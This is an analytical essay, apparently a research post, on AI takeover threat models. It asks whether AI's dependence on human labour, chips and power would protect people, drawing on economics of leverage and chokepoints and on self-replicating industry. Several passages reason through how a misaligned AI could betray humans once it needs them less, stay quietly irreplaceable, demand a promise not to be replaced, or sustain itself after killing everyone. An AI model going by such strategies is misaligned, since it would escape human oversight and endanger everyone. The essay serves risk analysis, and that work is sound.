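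Refusing to cooperate can also hurt the people who refuse. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied armies. The Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed most, and banned food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, which also had other causes. People who tried to stop an AI by shutting down power stations would face a similar problem, because hospitals and water pumps use the same electricity. The leverage gained by refusing depends on which side can hold out longer, and an AI in control of critical systems could also refuse to run them.

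A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* suggested that an AI might realise it still needed humans and bargain with them, but expected a strong enough AI to get more or less what it wanted. That outcome seems likely if the AI could make separate offers to millions of people. It could pay the most useful workers very well and give everyone else a reason to fear losing their place. Each worker might want everyone to refuse, but not want to be the only one who did.

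People would be in a stronger position if they organised before a takeover. A government that still controlled its police and courts could require human staff at power stations and limit how much any company relied on AI. After a takeover, those staff would help people only if the staff were willing to defy whoever gave the orders.

### Would mutual need lead to cooperation?

A more hopeful view is that two sides that need each other have good reasons to get along. Such relationships are common in nature, even between animals that could harm each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. The wolves mostly leave the young alone and hunt rodents instead, which they catch more successfully near the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees but keep them instead, because bees pollinate crops and make honey.

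Greater intelligence could also make AI better at cooperating. An AI that was better at fighting people would probably also be better at finding trades that benefited both sides, or at getting what it wanted without conflict. So we can't conclude from its power alone that it would choose to fight. But cooperation might not be on good terms for people, just as bees have no say in their arrangement with beekeepers. The argument also gives no reason to expect cooperation to continue once one side stops being useful. For example, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced most of them.

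An AI could stop cooperating with people while it still needs them. Suppose working with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI, and it could instead seize resources worth 5 units, after which people would never work with it again. If it expects to need people for another ten years, cooperating is worth 10 units, which is more than it would gain by seizing the resources. If it expects to need them for only four more years, cooperating is worth 4 units, and seizing the resources is the better option for the AI. People could therefore suddenly lose the protection that AI's dependence gives them, even if that dependence was declining slowly and visibly.

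If people foresaw this, they might stop cooperating earlier, which would give the AI a reason to act earlier too. Uncertainty could help, because betraying people would be riskier for an AI that didn't know how long it would need them. But the example also shows why human allies should be wary of an AI's promise to look after them later, since they would be relying on the promise just when the AI had the least to lose by breaking it.

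Once AI no longer needed people, their survival would depend mostly on its goals. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a future in which powerful AIs keep people alive but powerless would be fragile. People would die out, quickly or slowly, if the AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them a little more.

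*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers the middle outcome more stable. It estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs took over. In the other 75% of cases, it expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the overall average is around half of everyone alive. The notes are labelled low-effort and very speculative, so these figures are rough. But even with so many deaths expected, they imply that AIs could rule people without outliving them.

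The estimate isn't higher mainly because AIs that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, since doing so would take so little. It would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A commenter objects that AIs that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give them even a small share of the resources, just as someone who likes apples a little but loves peaches may spend all their money on peaches.

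The notes suggest that AIs' dependence on humans during a takeover could make it either less or more deadly. AIs might spare people because they needed human allies for a while. But weaker AIs might kill more people than stronger ones would, because they would find it harder to secure power any other way.

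## Can control of a few critical systems matter more than share of output?

It can, if the systems are hard to replace. Share of output reflects what people pay for something, and they may pay far less than they would lose without it. Tap water is cheap, for example, but few cities could manage a week without it. This is a problem for premise 3 of the hopeful argument, that AI will account for a large share of world output before a takeover is possible. AI systems that ran a few things everyone relied on could have a lot of power while their share of output was still small.

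### Why losing a small industry can be so costly

Economists have a good reason to judge an industry's importance by its sales. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales. If those sales equal 4% of GDP and the industry's productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by 0.04%. This is true whatever the industry produces, because people who pay $100 for a little more electricity or for a few more clothes value either at about $100, so losing either would be about equally bad for them.

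Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to large losses. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that they are equally important, but losing half its electricity would harm a country far more than losing half of Walmart. Shoppers can go to another supermarket, but most electrical machines have no other source of power. As electricity gets scarcer, losing each additional unit does more damage.

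The damage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can stand in for another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones, and very high for two brands of petrol. In the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, workers can't move between industries. If an industry with a share *s* of total sales keeps only a fraction *A* of its productivity, total output as a fraction of its old level is

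*Y* = (*s* × *A*^((*e* − 1)/*e*) + 1 − *s*)^(*e*/(*e* − 1))

where *e* is the elasticity. Suppose a country loses half of an input with a 4% share, and the elasticity is 0.1. The two exponents are then −9 and −1/9. Since 0.5^−9 is 512, the expression in the outer brackets comes to 0.04 × 512 + 0.96 = 21.44, and *Y* is 0.71. Total output falls by 29%. Going by share alone, one would expect it to fall by 2.7%.

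| Loss of the input | Fall in total output, going by share alone | Fall in total output if the elasticity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 29% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 64% |

Doubling the same input, however, would raise total output by only about 0.5%. An AI system could therefore add very little to measured output as it grew, yet losing it could still do great economic damage.

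The 29% figure assumes that nobody can respond. If workers could move freely into the damaged industry, the loss would be only 3.7%, because the extra workers would make up for most of the lost productivity. Few people can learn a new trade in a week, but many can in a few years, so a sudden loss does much more damage than a slow one.

An elasticity of 0.1 across a whole economy is also an illustration. In their main simulation of the American economy, Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity close to zero between different materials and parts, but 0.9 between the things households buy. They estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cost 0.61% of world output, compared with 0.23% under the usual method, which doesn't account for how hard oil is to replace. Both figures are far below 29%, partly because the world never lost close to half its oil.

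### Leverage depends on the alternatives

Leverage is the ability to get one's way because refusing would hurt others more than complying. In the sociology paper *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) traced it to dependence. People depend on someone more if they badly want what that person controls, and less if they can easily get it elsewhere. One side's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Power is therefore specific to a relationship, and a water company with a lot of power over most households may have none over a farmer with a well.

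The classic study of leverage in international trade is a 1945 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes how the book examined Nazi Germany's organisation of its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman accepted that trade benefits both sides but argued that it needn't benefit them equally. A small country that sells half its exports to a large one has much more to lose than its partner if trade stops.

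*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same economists, gives a more exact account. A country facing a powerful supplier's demands must choose between bearing the cost of meeting them and losing access to everything the supplier controls. If losing access would cost the country $10 billion, it should accept any demand that costs less than that and refuse any that costs more. The supplier can raise this limit by threatening to withdraw several things at once or by making the alternatives worse.

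Leverage falls quickly once there is a usable alternative. According to Clayton and colleagues, a country that controls 95% of an input can dictate terms, but it has much less leverage at 85% because its targets have somewhere else to go. Under a standard formula, losing a supplier with a market share of *s* multiplies the effective cost of the input by (1 − *s*)^(−1/4), if the elasticity of substitution between rival suppliers is 5 and the smaller ones can expand without raising their prices. The cost rises by 216% if the lost supplier had 99% of the market, 78% if it had 90%, and 19% if it had half. So a rival weakens the dominant supplier's leverage more by growing from 1% to 10% of the market than by growing from 10% to 50%.

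### How hubs become chokepoints

A chokepoint is a system or input that much else depends on and that nobody can quickly replace. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how chokepoints can arise without anyone planning them. Banks want to use the messaging service that other banks already use, and people join the social network their friends are on. The operators of the most popular hubs also learn the most from their users, which helps them improve the hubs and attract more users. Eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and nobody can easily leave unless many others leave too.

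Governments can use these hubs to collect the information that passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off from them, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use it. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, the service banks use to arrange international transfers, so they could monitor payments and exclude countries. The United States could also collect information from the internet, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

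Farrell and Newman found that finance and the internet had become more centralised. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had been more optimistic. They thought that countries in such networks would depend on each other, and that lopsided relationships would become more equal over time as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman accept that their argument probably doesn't apply to ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

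A popular AI model could be a hub in both senses. It reads its customers' documents and code, so whoever controls it could learn a lot about them, and if it stopped working, they would all lose it at once. But authority over the model currently belongs to the company that runs it and the government that regulates that company. An AI would have leverage of its own only if it could refuse to work and its operators couldn't overrule it.

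### How long has leverage lasted?

Germany's loss of Russian gas shows how quickly an economy can find substitutes. In 2021 Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas and 30% of its primary energy, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people predicted that a cut-off would cause economic collapse. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that losing all Russian energy would reduce German GDP by only 0.5–3%. *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo* (Geerolf) objected that the forecast's methods were biased towards small losses.

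Russia cut off the gas that summer. Moll and colleagues report that Germany used about 20% less gas, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Other suppliers covered much of the rest. The economy contracted mildly for one quarter and then stagnated, though energy-intensive industries cut production sharply and real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950. Within a year, Russia had lost most of its leverage over Germany's gas supply.

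Leverage can last much longer if substitutes require new technology or new institutions:

- **Oil.** After exporting countries restricted supply in 1973, the price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974. It peaked at $37 in 1980, after more restrictions, a revolution in Iran and a war. The exporters' pricing system then fell apart in the early 1980s, so their leverage lasted roughly a decade.
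- **Financial services.** The United States and its allies control 80–90% or more of the financial services that many countries use. After 2014, when Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea, Russia spent eight years developing its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.
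- **Lithography.** The Netherlands has not let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019. If China starts making chips with its own version around 2030, that chokepoint will have lasted about 11 years. Chinese companies also responded to American restrictions on chips by doing more research at home.

Finding a substitute for one stage of production may leave a chokepoint at another. China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it restricted exports and other countries began opening mines. dnhkng's blog post *The Silicon Leash* estimates that China now mines only 60–70% of the total. But China still does most of the processing, which is why it could use rare earths as leverage again in 2025.

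People with leverage can also use it to make themselves harder to replace. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers, roughly 0.03% of American workers, went on strike at ports on the East and Gulf coasts. Within three days their employers had offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The final contract also restricted automation of the dockworkers' jobs.

### How much would it cost to lose AI?

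Most companies could probably have coped without AI at the start of 2026. Few of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen AI have any effect on productivity. Companies have bought much more AI since then, but most of their employees still remember how to work without it.

The two largest AI developers now earn about an eighth of 1% of world output. If that were AI's share and the elasticity were 2, losing half of all AI would cut world output by less than 0.1%. If the elasticity were 0.1, the same loss would cut it by about 5%. Today's AI is probably closer to the first case, but it could move towards the second with no increase in revenue if companies stopped training people to do the work and reorganised around machines.

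Reliance on AI is probably growing fastest in software, where coding agents brought in much of the new revenue in 2026. Programmers who lost these agents could still write code, but more slowly. They might struggle to repair programs that no person had read closely.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, much more than CrowdStrike's yearly revenue of about $3 billion. The outage shows that losing a small supplier's system can cost far more than customers pay for it, though this wasn't a failure of AI and most of the computers were working again within days.

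Banks rely on machine learning to screen card payments for fraud. A bank that handles 10 million payments a day would need 50,000 people to check them by hand if each checked 200 a day, so it couldn't easily go back to using people. Automated systems can also disrupt markets by withdrawing. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and many trading programs stopped because the prices looked wrong. That left fewer buyers and made the fall worse, although prices mostly recovered within half an hour.

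Armed forces use AI to sort through more surveillance images than their analysts could look at. Losing the AI for a week might hardly matter in peacetime but could be disastrous during a battle. The leverage from controlling a system therefore depends on how urgently people need it as well as how much they use it.

A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can often switch to the other, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In August 2026 the two companies together had only a little over half of the generative AI market, far below the 95% control that leaves customers with almost no alternative. But rival models often run on chips from the same factories and in data centres owned by the same few cloud companies. If those factories or data centres failed, switching to another model might not help.

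### What could people withhold from AI?

People have leverage over AI because they control its chips, power and data centres. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would depend on people for at least 10–20 years, mainly because of chips. An advanced fab costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. Samsung uses the same EUV machines as TSMC, but by dnhkng's figures only about half of its most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with over 90% of TSMC's. dnhkng attributes the gap to unwritten know-how, which an AI couldn't force unwilling engineers to share.

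The gap between the two companies is good evidence that know-how is hard to copy, but weaker evidence that an AI would be helpless without it. If only half of a fab's chips work, each working chip costs a little under twice as much as it would if 90% did. That is a serious problem for a company with competitors, but an AI that had already taken over might tolerate it.

The post also argues that an AI couldn't keep the chip industry going while the rest of the economy collapsed. Fabs break even at around 70% of capacity and can't survive for long below 50–60%. Their chemical suppliers also sell to makers of cars and medical devices, and might close if those customers disappeared. This gives an AI a reason to keep the wider economy running even if nobody threatens it.

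But chipmakers have managed without important suppliers before. Ukraine provided roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon before 2022, when the war shut down its main producers. Chipmakers used up their stocks, found other sources and kept making chips. An input can look like a chokepoint because one supplier is cheapest, even though others could take over fairly quickly.

Cutting off the supply of chips would also be a slow form of leverage, because it would stop AI from growing long before it stopped AI from running. If AI chips last about six years, and a data centre has equal numbers of every age, it will still have two-thirds of its chips two years after deliveries stop. If the number of chips has been doubling every year, most are new and the decline starts even more slowly.

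Cutting off electricity works much faster, but someone has to be willing to do it. At its October run rate, Anthropic earns about $220 million a day, so its owners would lose a lot of money from even a short shutdown. A government has less direct revenue at stake, but would have to consider every hospital, bank and army unit that used the AI. As AI becomes more useful, people lose more by using their leverage over it.

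People and AI could come to depend heavily on each other. Emerson argued that when two sides depend on each other equally, each can still have a great deal of control over the other. For example, a government might tolerate bad behaviour from an AI that ran its payment system, and the AI might keep most of its promises because the government controlled its electricity.

### Could an AI make use of its leverage?

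An AI's threat to stop working might not be credible. If it refused, its operators could shut it down, retrain it or go back to last month's version. The AI could lose everything over what might be a week's disruption for its customers. The threat would be more believable if the operators had no older version that could do the job, or if the AI ran something they couldn't restart without it.

Customers would also have to believe that the AI would make no more demands if they gave in. Suppose a company would lose $100 million by switching to another AI, and its current AI demands something that would cost $60 million. The company should accept if this is the only demand. But if it expects a similar demand next year, accepting both would cost $120 million, and it would do better to switch at once. An AI that couldn't credibly promise to stop at one demand might therefore get nothing.

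Once an AI had used its leverage, people would know about that leverage and try to reduce it. Emerson identified four ways for the weaker side of a relationship to restore the balance. With AI, people could learn to want less of what it provides, find other sources, make it value something they control, or join together so that it couldn't play them off against each other. Even a modest reserve can help a lot. In the example of the input with a 4% share, limiting the loss to a quarter of the supply instead of half would reduce the damage from 29% of output to 4.4%. For AI, the reserve might be a second supplier and some employees who still practised doing the work themselves.

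However, this gives a patient AI a reason not to use its leverage early. Clayton and colleagues find in their theory of coercion that a dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. An AI that remained cheap, reliable and undemanding could likewise become very hard to replace before anyone worried about depending on it.

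Leverage is also hard to measure because targets give in to the most powerful threats before anyone carries them out. Clayton and colleagues address this by using language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for mentions of pressure from governments. This method can find threats that people have made and discussed, but it would miss an AI's leverage if the AI had never threatened anyone, or if managers were already avoiding decisions they thought it might resist.

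AI systems might also fail to act together. If ten unrelated systems each had a tenth of the market, the formula for rival suppliers implies that losing one would raise the effective cost by less than 3%. The other nine would gain customers by continuing to work. If all ten refused to work at the same time, customers would have no AI left to switch to. Copies of the same model might act alike without agreeing to, because they have the same training. It is much less clear that models from competing companies would, particularly if each could gain by working while the others refused.

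People have the same problem. If the United States switched off its data centres, China could keep its own running and gain an advantage. A company that refused to serve a dangerous AI might lose the business to a competitor.

Leverage usually brings concessions rather than control. A threat to stop processing payments might get an AI more computing power, but it wouldn't make soldiers obey its orders. The danger is greater if each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. An AI with this leverage might ask for a promise not to replace it, like the one the dockworkers got.

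## How small an industry could keep AI running without people?

The industry could be tiny if the AI only had to last a few decades, because people would leave behind a huge amount of working hardware. Making new chips would take a far more complicated industry, though not necessarily a large one.

Most of today's economy feeds, houses, treats, transports and entertains people, and an AI could do without nearly all of that if people were gone. This is a problem for premise 5 of the hopeful argument, that AI can't stop needing people until it runs most of the economy. AI would still need a minimal industrial base, meaning the smallest set of machines, materials, energy sources and know-how that could sustain it without people. Estimates of its size range from a solar panel and two robots to something as big as the world economy.

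### Lasting, maintaining and growing

The estimates differ so much partly because they are estimates of different things. An AI could last for a while on the chips, solar panels and spare parts that people had already made. To maintain itself indefinitely, it would have to make new ones as quickly as the old ones wore out, and to grow, it would have to make them faster than that.

Cuba's old cars show how long people can keep machines running without building replacements. After imports from the United States stopped in the early 1960s, Cuban mechanics kept many thousands of American cars on the road for more than half a century, using home-made parts and engines from other vehicles. They didn't need a car industry to do this, but without one they couldn't make more of them.

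Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires growth. She adds that AIs would eventually have to cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves against rare disasters, such as geomagnetic storms. A lower standard may matter more for people, because an AI could kill everyone even if it would break down 40 years later and so fail Cotra's test. If it expected to learn how to make chips within those 40 years, it wouldn't regard killing everyone as suicide.

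### How much of itself can a factory make?

Engineers who study self-copying machines use "closure" to mean the share of a system's parts that the system can make itself. A system with 100% closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside.

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-replicating machines seriously. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, checks each one, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a copy of itself. Then it copies the tape and switches the new machine on.

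This is logically possible, but the machine's parts are already made. The more complicated those parts are, the less impressive the copying is. In an extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. A world full of abandoned computers would be much like von Neumann's sea of parts. An AI could copy itself there with very little industry, and its closure would start to matter only when the working parts ran out.

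Full closure is hard to reach because filling one gap tends to open others. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that does, but then the factory must be able to make that machine too. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that a factory has to make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. It also needs energy and a way to control the work. They cite the factories of the United States as proof that a set of factories can make more factories. But those factories use human workers and today rely on machines from abroad, so the example proves only that something the size of a large economy is big enough.

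NASA looked for a smaller industry that could run on the Moon. A 1979 workshop estimated that 100 tonnes of machinery there would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, but less than 20 years if the machinery also copied itself. The next year, a NASA summer study designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe robots that would dig up lunar soil and bring it to the factory. The factory would extract the useful elements, make them into parts and electronics, and assemble those into more machines. NASA never funded the plan. According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016), the plan also assumed only 80% closure, meaning that a fifth of each new factory's mass would have come from Earth.

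*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with less and building up to full closure. The first set of equipment would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include five small excavators, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It would make a cruder, heavier second generation from poor alloys, and later generations would improve until they needed nothing from Earth.

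| Plan | Mass sent to the Moon | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 study | 100 tonnes at the start | 80% | New factories with a fifth of their mass from Earth |
| Metzger and colleagues, slower version | 12 tonnes in total | Rises to 100% | 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots |
| Metzger and colleagues, faster version | 41 tonnes in total | Rises to 100% | Up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoid robots |

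Chips come last in this plan. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95% and the fifth 99%, but chips come from Earth until the fifth generation has its own lithography machines. Electronics account for only about 5% of the mass of the first set of equipment, so an industry could make 95% of its equipment by mass and still be unable to make chips.

Freitas and Merkle call such missing pieces "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people need in small amounts but can't make in their bodies. Real machines need them too. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a 3D printer that can print some of its own plastic parts. Alex Ellery, who uses the printer in his research on self-copying machines, wants it to eventually make most of its parts, including metal ones. But a lunar version might at first need circuits, motors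 and sensors from Earth.

A stock of vitamin parts lasts much longer if the industry isn't growing. Suppose AIs run 1,000 tonnes of machinery with 95% closure and replace a tenth of it every year. They need 5 tonnes of salvaged vitamin parts a year, so a stock of 500 tonnes would last a century. If they instead double the machinery every year, they need 50 tonnes of these parts in the first year, 100 in the second and 200 in the third, and the stock runs out during the fourth.

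The lunar studies show that a small self-maintaining industry isn't absurd, but they don't show that 156 tonnes, roughly the weight of one of ASML's EUV machines, would be enough for AI. Metzger and colleagues rely on cruder chips, which they think would be adequate for robots that learn about as well as a mouse. They also assume that people on Earth supply the knowledge and operate the early robots remotely. Metzger later warned that the model might prove "far too simplistic" without people on the Moon to repair broken hardware.

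### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes the smallest industry. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) considers a small team whose AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In the comments, he and a reader argued about whether such an AI would still need human industry.

The reader accepted for the sake of argument that the AI could exist, but thought it would depend on people while it gradually developed replacements for them. Byrnes thought the AI could quickly get money, hack into computers and induce people to release pandemics, and that if the electricity grid then failed, it could rebuild from a single chip with a solar panel and a robot. The reader replied that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, because trade would collapse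 and nobody would supply the parts. The reader thought that with so little computing power and fewer easily accessible resources, the AI might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover.

To find out where they disagreed, Byrnes simplified the example. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can also build more robots from scrap. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

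The reader answered that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes said he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid fails, but a skilled engineer could get around that with car batteries and wires, so the AI should be able to too. The reader had missed this assumption and now agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

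They still disagreed about how much the delay mattered. The reader thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy that people no longer mattered, and that the time this took was very valuable to people. For example, safeguards on AI companies' own servers would be more effective if an escaped copy couldn't do much elsewhere. Byrnes had already conceded that the AI would need a long time before it could make its own chips, but he thought it would have as much time as it needed.

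The reader's concession applies to a world where everyone is already dead and the AI has working robots, independent power and a chip powerful enough to run it. If any of these were missing, the result could be quite different.

### How long would the hardware last?

Solar panels would probably be the AI's smallest problem. Manufacturers design rooftop panels to last 25–30 years, and many would still produce some electricity after that. A high-end gaming graphics card can use about 450 watts, while a household panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, including nights and cloudy days. To run one card around the clock, the AI would need six or seven panels, plus batteries for the night. Batteries wear out sooner than panels, so it might prefer to work only when the sun shone.

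Robots are a bigger problem. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee says a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

Two robots could repair each other, but if both broke down at once, neither could be repaired. Suppose each robot independently has a 10% chance of breaking down in any month, and a working robot can always repair the others by the next month. The chance that both break down in the same month is then 1%, which adds up to a 45% chance over five years. With four robots, the chance that all of them break down together at some point in those five years is only about 0.6%. The AI would therefore be very vulnerable at first and much safer once it had a few more robots.

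Another sceptic suspected that robots made from scrap would lose reliability and precision with each generation. Suppose a factory-made robot works for ten months, and building a new one takes eight months of robot labour. The population can grow if copies last as long as the original. But if each copy lasts only 90% as long as the robot that built it, the third generation of copies lasts 7.3 months, which is too short for a robot to build its own replacement.

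But copies don't have to get worse. The roboticist Charles Rosen, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that early lathes could make parts for better lathes. An AI would also find plenty of machine tools and factory-made motors. Whether the robot population grew or died out would depend on how much of each robot the AI had to make from scratch.

Chips have no moving parts, which helps them last. Byrnes expects graphics processors to last for decades if the AI keeps them clean and runs them well below their normal temperature. AI Impacts estimates that they last five to seven years in data centres, where they are used heavily. The fans and power supplies around a chip may fail first, but an AI could replace these more easily.

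If a tenth of the remaining chips fail every year, half are left after 6.6 years and a tenth after 22.

| Chips lost each year | Half left after | A tenth left after | A thousandth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 114 years | 342 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 45 years | 135 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 22 years | 66 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 10 years | 31 years |

Real chips wouldn't fail this evenly. If most wore out at about the same age, the AI might lose few for years and then many at once. But it could ration its chips. Suppose it starts with 100 million, runs 10 million and stores the rest. If 10% of the running chips fail each year, it needs a million replacements annually, so its reserve lasts 90 years, provided that stored chips don't deteriorate.

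### How many chips does one AI need?

Byrnes's proposal depends heavily on how little computing power a very capable AI might need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated a 75% chance that one high-end gaming card could run an AI with von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed, once people have known how to build such an AI for a few years and had time to make it more efficient.

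Byrnes based the estimate on the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. If a computer needs about one calculation per signal, it has to do at most 100 trillion per second. The gaming card he had in mind can do 83 trillion. He also expected that a computer could save a lot of computation by using the brain's methods without simulating its cells.

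Memory is another constraint. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his overall estimate.

Other estimates are much higher. The median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 300,000 trillion calculations per second, or about 3,600 gaming cards, for an AI that Byrnes thought would be less capable than his. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that only a small part of the brain is active at any moment, and that graphics processors run such circuits very differently. Byrnes thought he was most likely to be wrong if researchers missed some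 principle that makes the brain efficient and made up for it with more hardware. Today's leading models run in data centres, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

The number of chips per AI strongly affects what an AI could do with salvaged hardware. If it starts with 100 million chips and loses 10% a year, the results are roughly as follows.

| Chips needed per AI | AIs at the start | AIs after 22 years | AIs after 66 years |
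|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 3,600 | 28,000 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Byrnes accepts that his story "basically falls apart" if every robot needs 10,000 high-end processors to control it. One AI might be able to direct many robots by leaving simple movements to an autopilot, but it would still need all 10,000 processors from the start. They would use about 4.5 megawatts, the average output of more than 60,000 household solar panels.

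The reader's argument about the grid would then be much stronger. Two robots could perhaps wire a few solar panels to a gaming computer before its battery ran out, but they couldn't keep a data centre running while the grid collapsed. The AI would need its own solar farm or power station, already connected, and enough robots to maintain it. All this would still be a tiny fraction of the economy, but someone would have to build it in advance.

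### Could AI make chips more simply?

To maintain itself indefinitely, an AI would have to make chips. Byrnes thinks chipmaking could be much simpler, because companies have designed their supply chains to keep costs low rather than to be simple. For example, a machine can draw a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons. This can produce finer details than EUV, and Byrnes believes the machines would be far easier to build. But they are so slow that matching today's output might require millions of them, in warehouses covering square kilometres. An AI might pay for that if it had no cheaper option, although no company would.

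An AI that only replaced its losses would need far fewer. Suppose an electron-beam machine takes 100 hours to pattern one layer of a wafer, and each wafer needs 50 layers. One machine can then finish about 1.75 wafers a year, or a little over 50 chips if each wafer yields 30 working ones. If a tenth of its chips were lost every year, an AI population with 1,000 chips would need two machines, and one with 10 million chips would need about 19,000.

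But patterning is only one part of making chips. Even the smaller population would need very pure silicon, special gases and chemicals, and machines to add and remove thin layers of material. It would need a whole furnace even if it used only a thousandth as many chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making microchips might weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips it makes in one cycle. At one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips.

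Older kinds of chip are easier to make but slower. If a simple chip did a thousandth as much work as a modern one, an AI that now needs one modern chip would need 1,000 simple ones, along with the electricity to run them. So an AI would have to choose between building a more complicated industry and a larger one.

Premise 5 is therefore probably wrong about how much AI would have to produce, but closer to the truth about how many different things it would have to do. A small population of AIs might maintain itself with far less than 1% of today's output. But it would still need some version of most processes in the chip industry and the industries that supply it. We couldn't tell from AI's share of the economy whether it could carry out all of these processes.

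*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives a much larger estimate, arguing that an AI's robotic infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, with chip factories as the main difficulty. But in its scenario the AI controls one country while the others can still attack it, so it needs weapons, hidden data centres and enough spare capacity to survive a war. An AI alone on Earth would need none of these. An AI might therefore need an industry that large to defeat people, but a much smaller one to keep running without them.

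### Learning with nobody to ask

Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers closely resembles Byrnes's scenario. Lee guesses that people would need decades to restart the fabs. If AIs took similarly long, say 30 years, and lost 10% of their chips each year, they would have about 4% left by the end. With fewer chips they could also do less research, so their progress might slow just as the need for it became urgent.

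The missing knowledge would mostly concern unusual problems. In the same conversation, Lee says he expects that fabs have already automated most routine work, and that they need people largely because machines sometimes break and fixing them takes very specific knowledge.

Cotra thinks AI could acquire this knowledge through training or trial and error, and expects it to learn many jobs at once. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because their developers trained them on a wide range of text. If physical skills spread the same way, AI wouldn't need separate training to do each obscure supplier's work. But language models learned from an enormous supply of examples on the internet, and there is no comparable record of what an experienced technician feels and does when a pump begins to fail.

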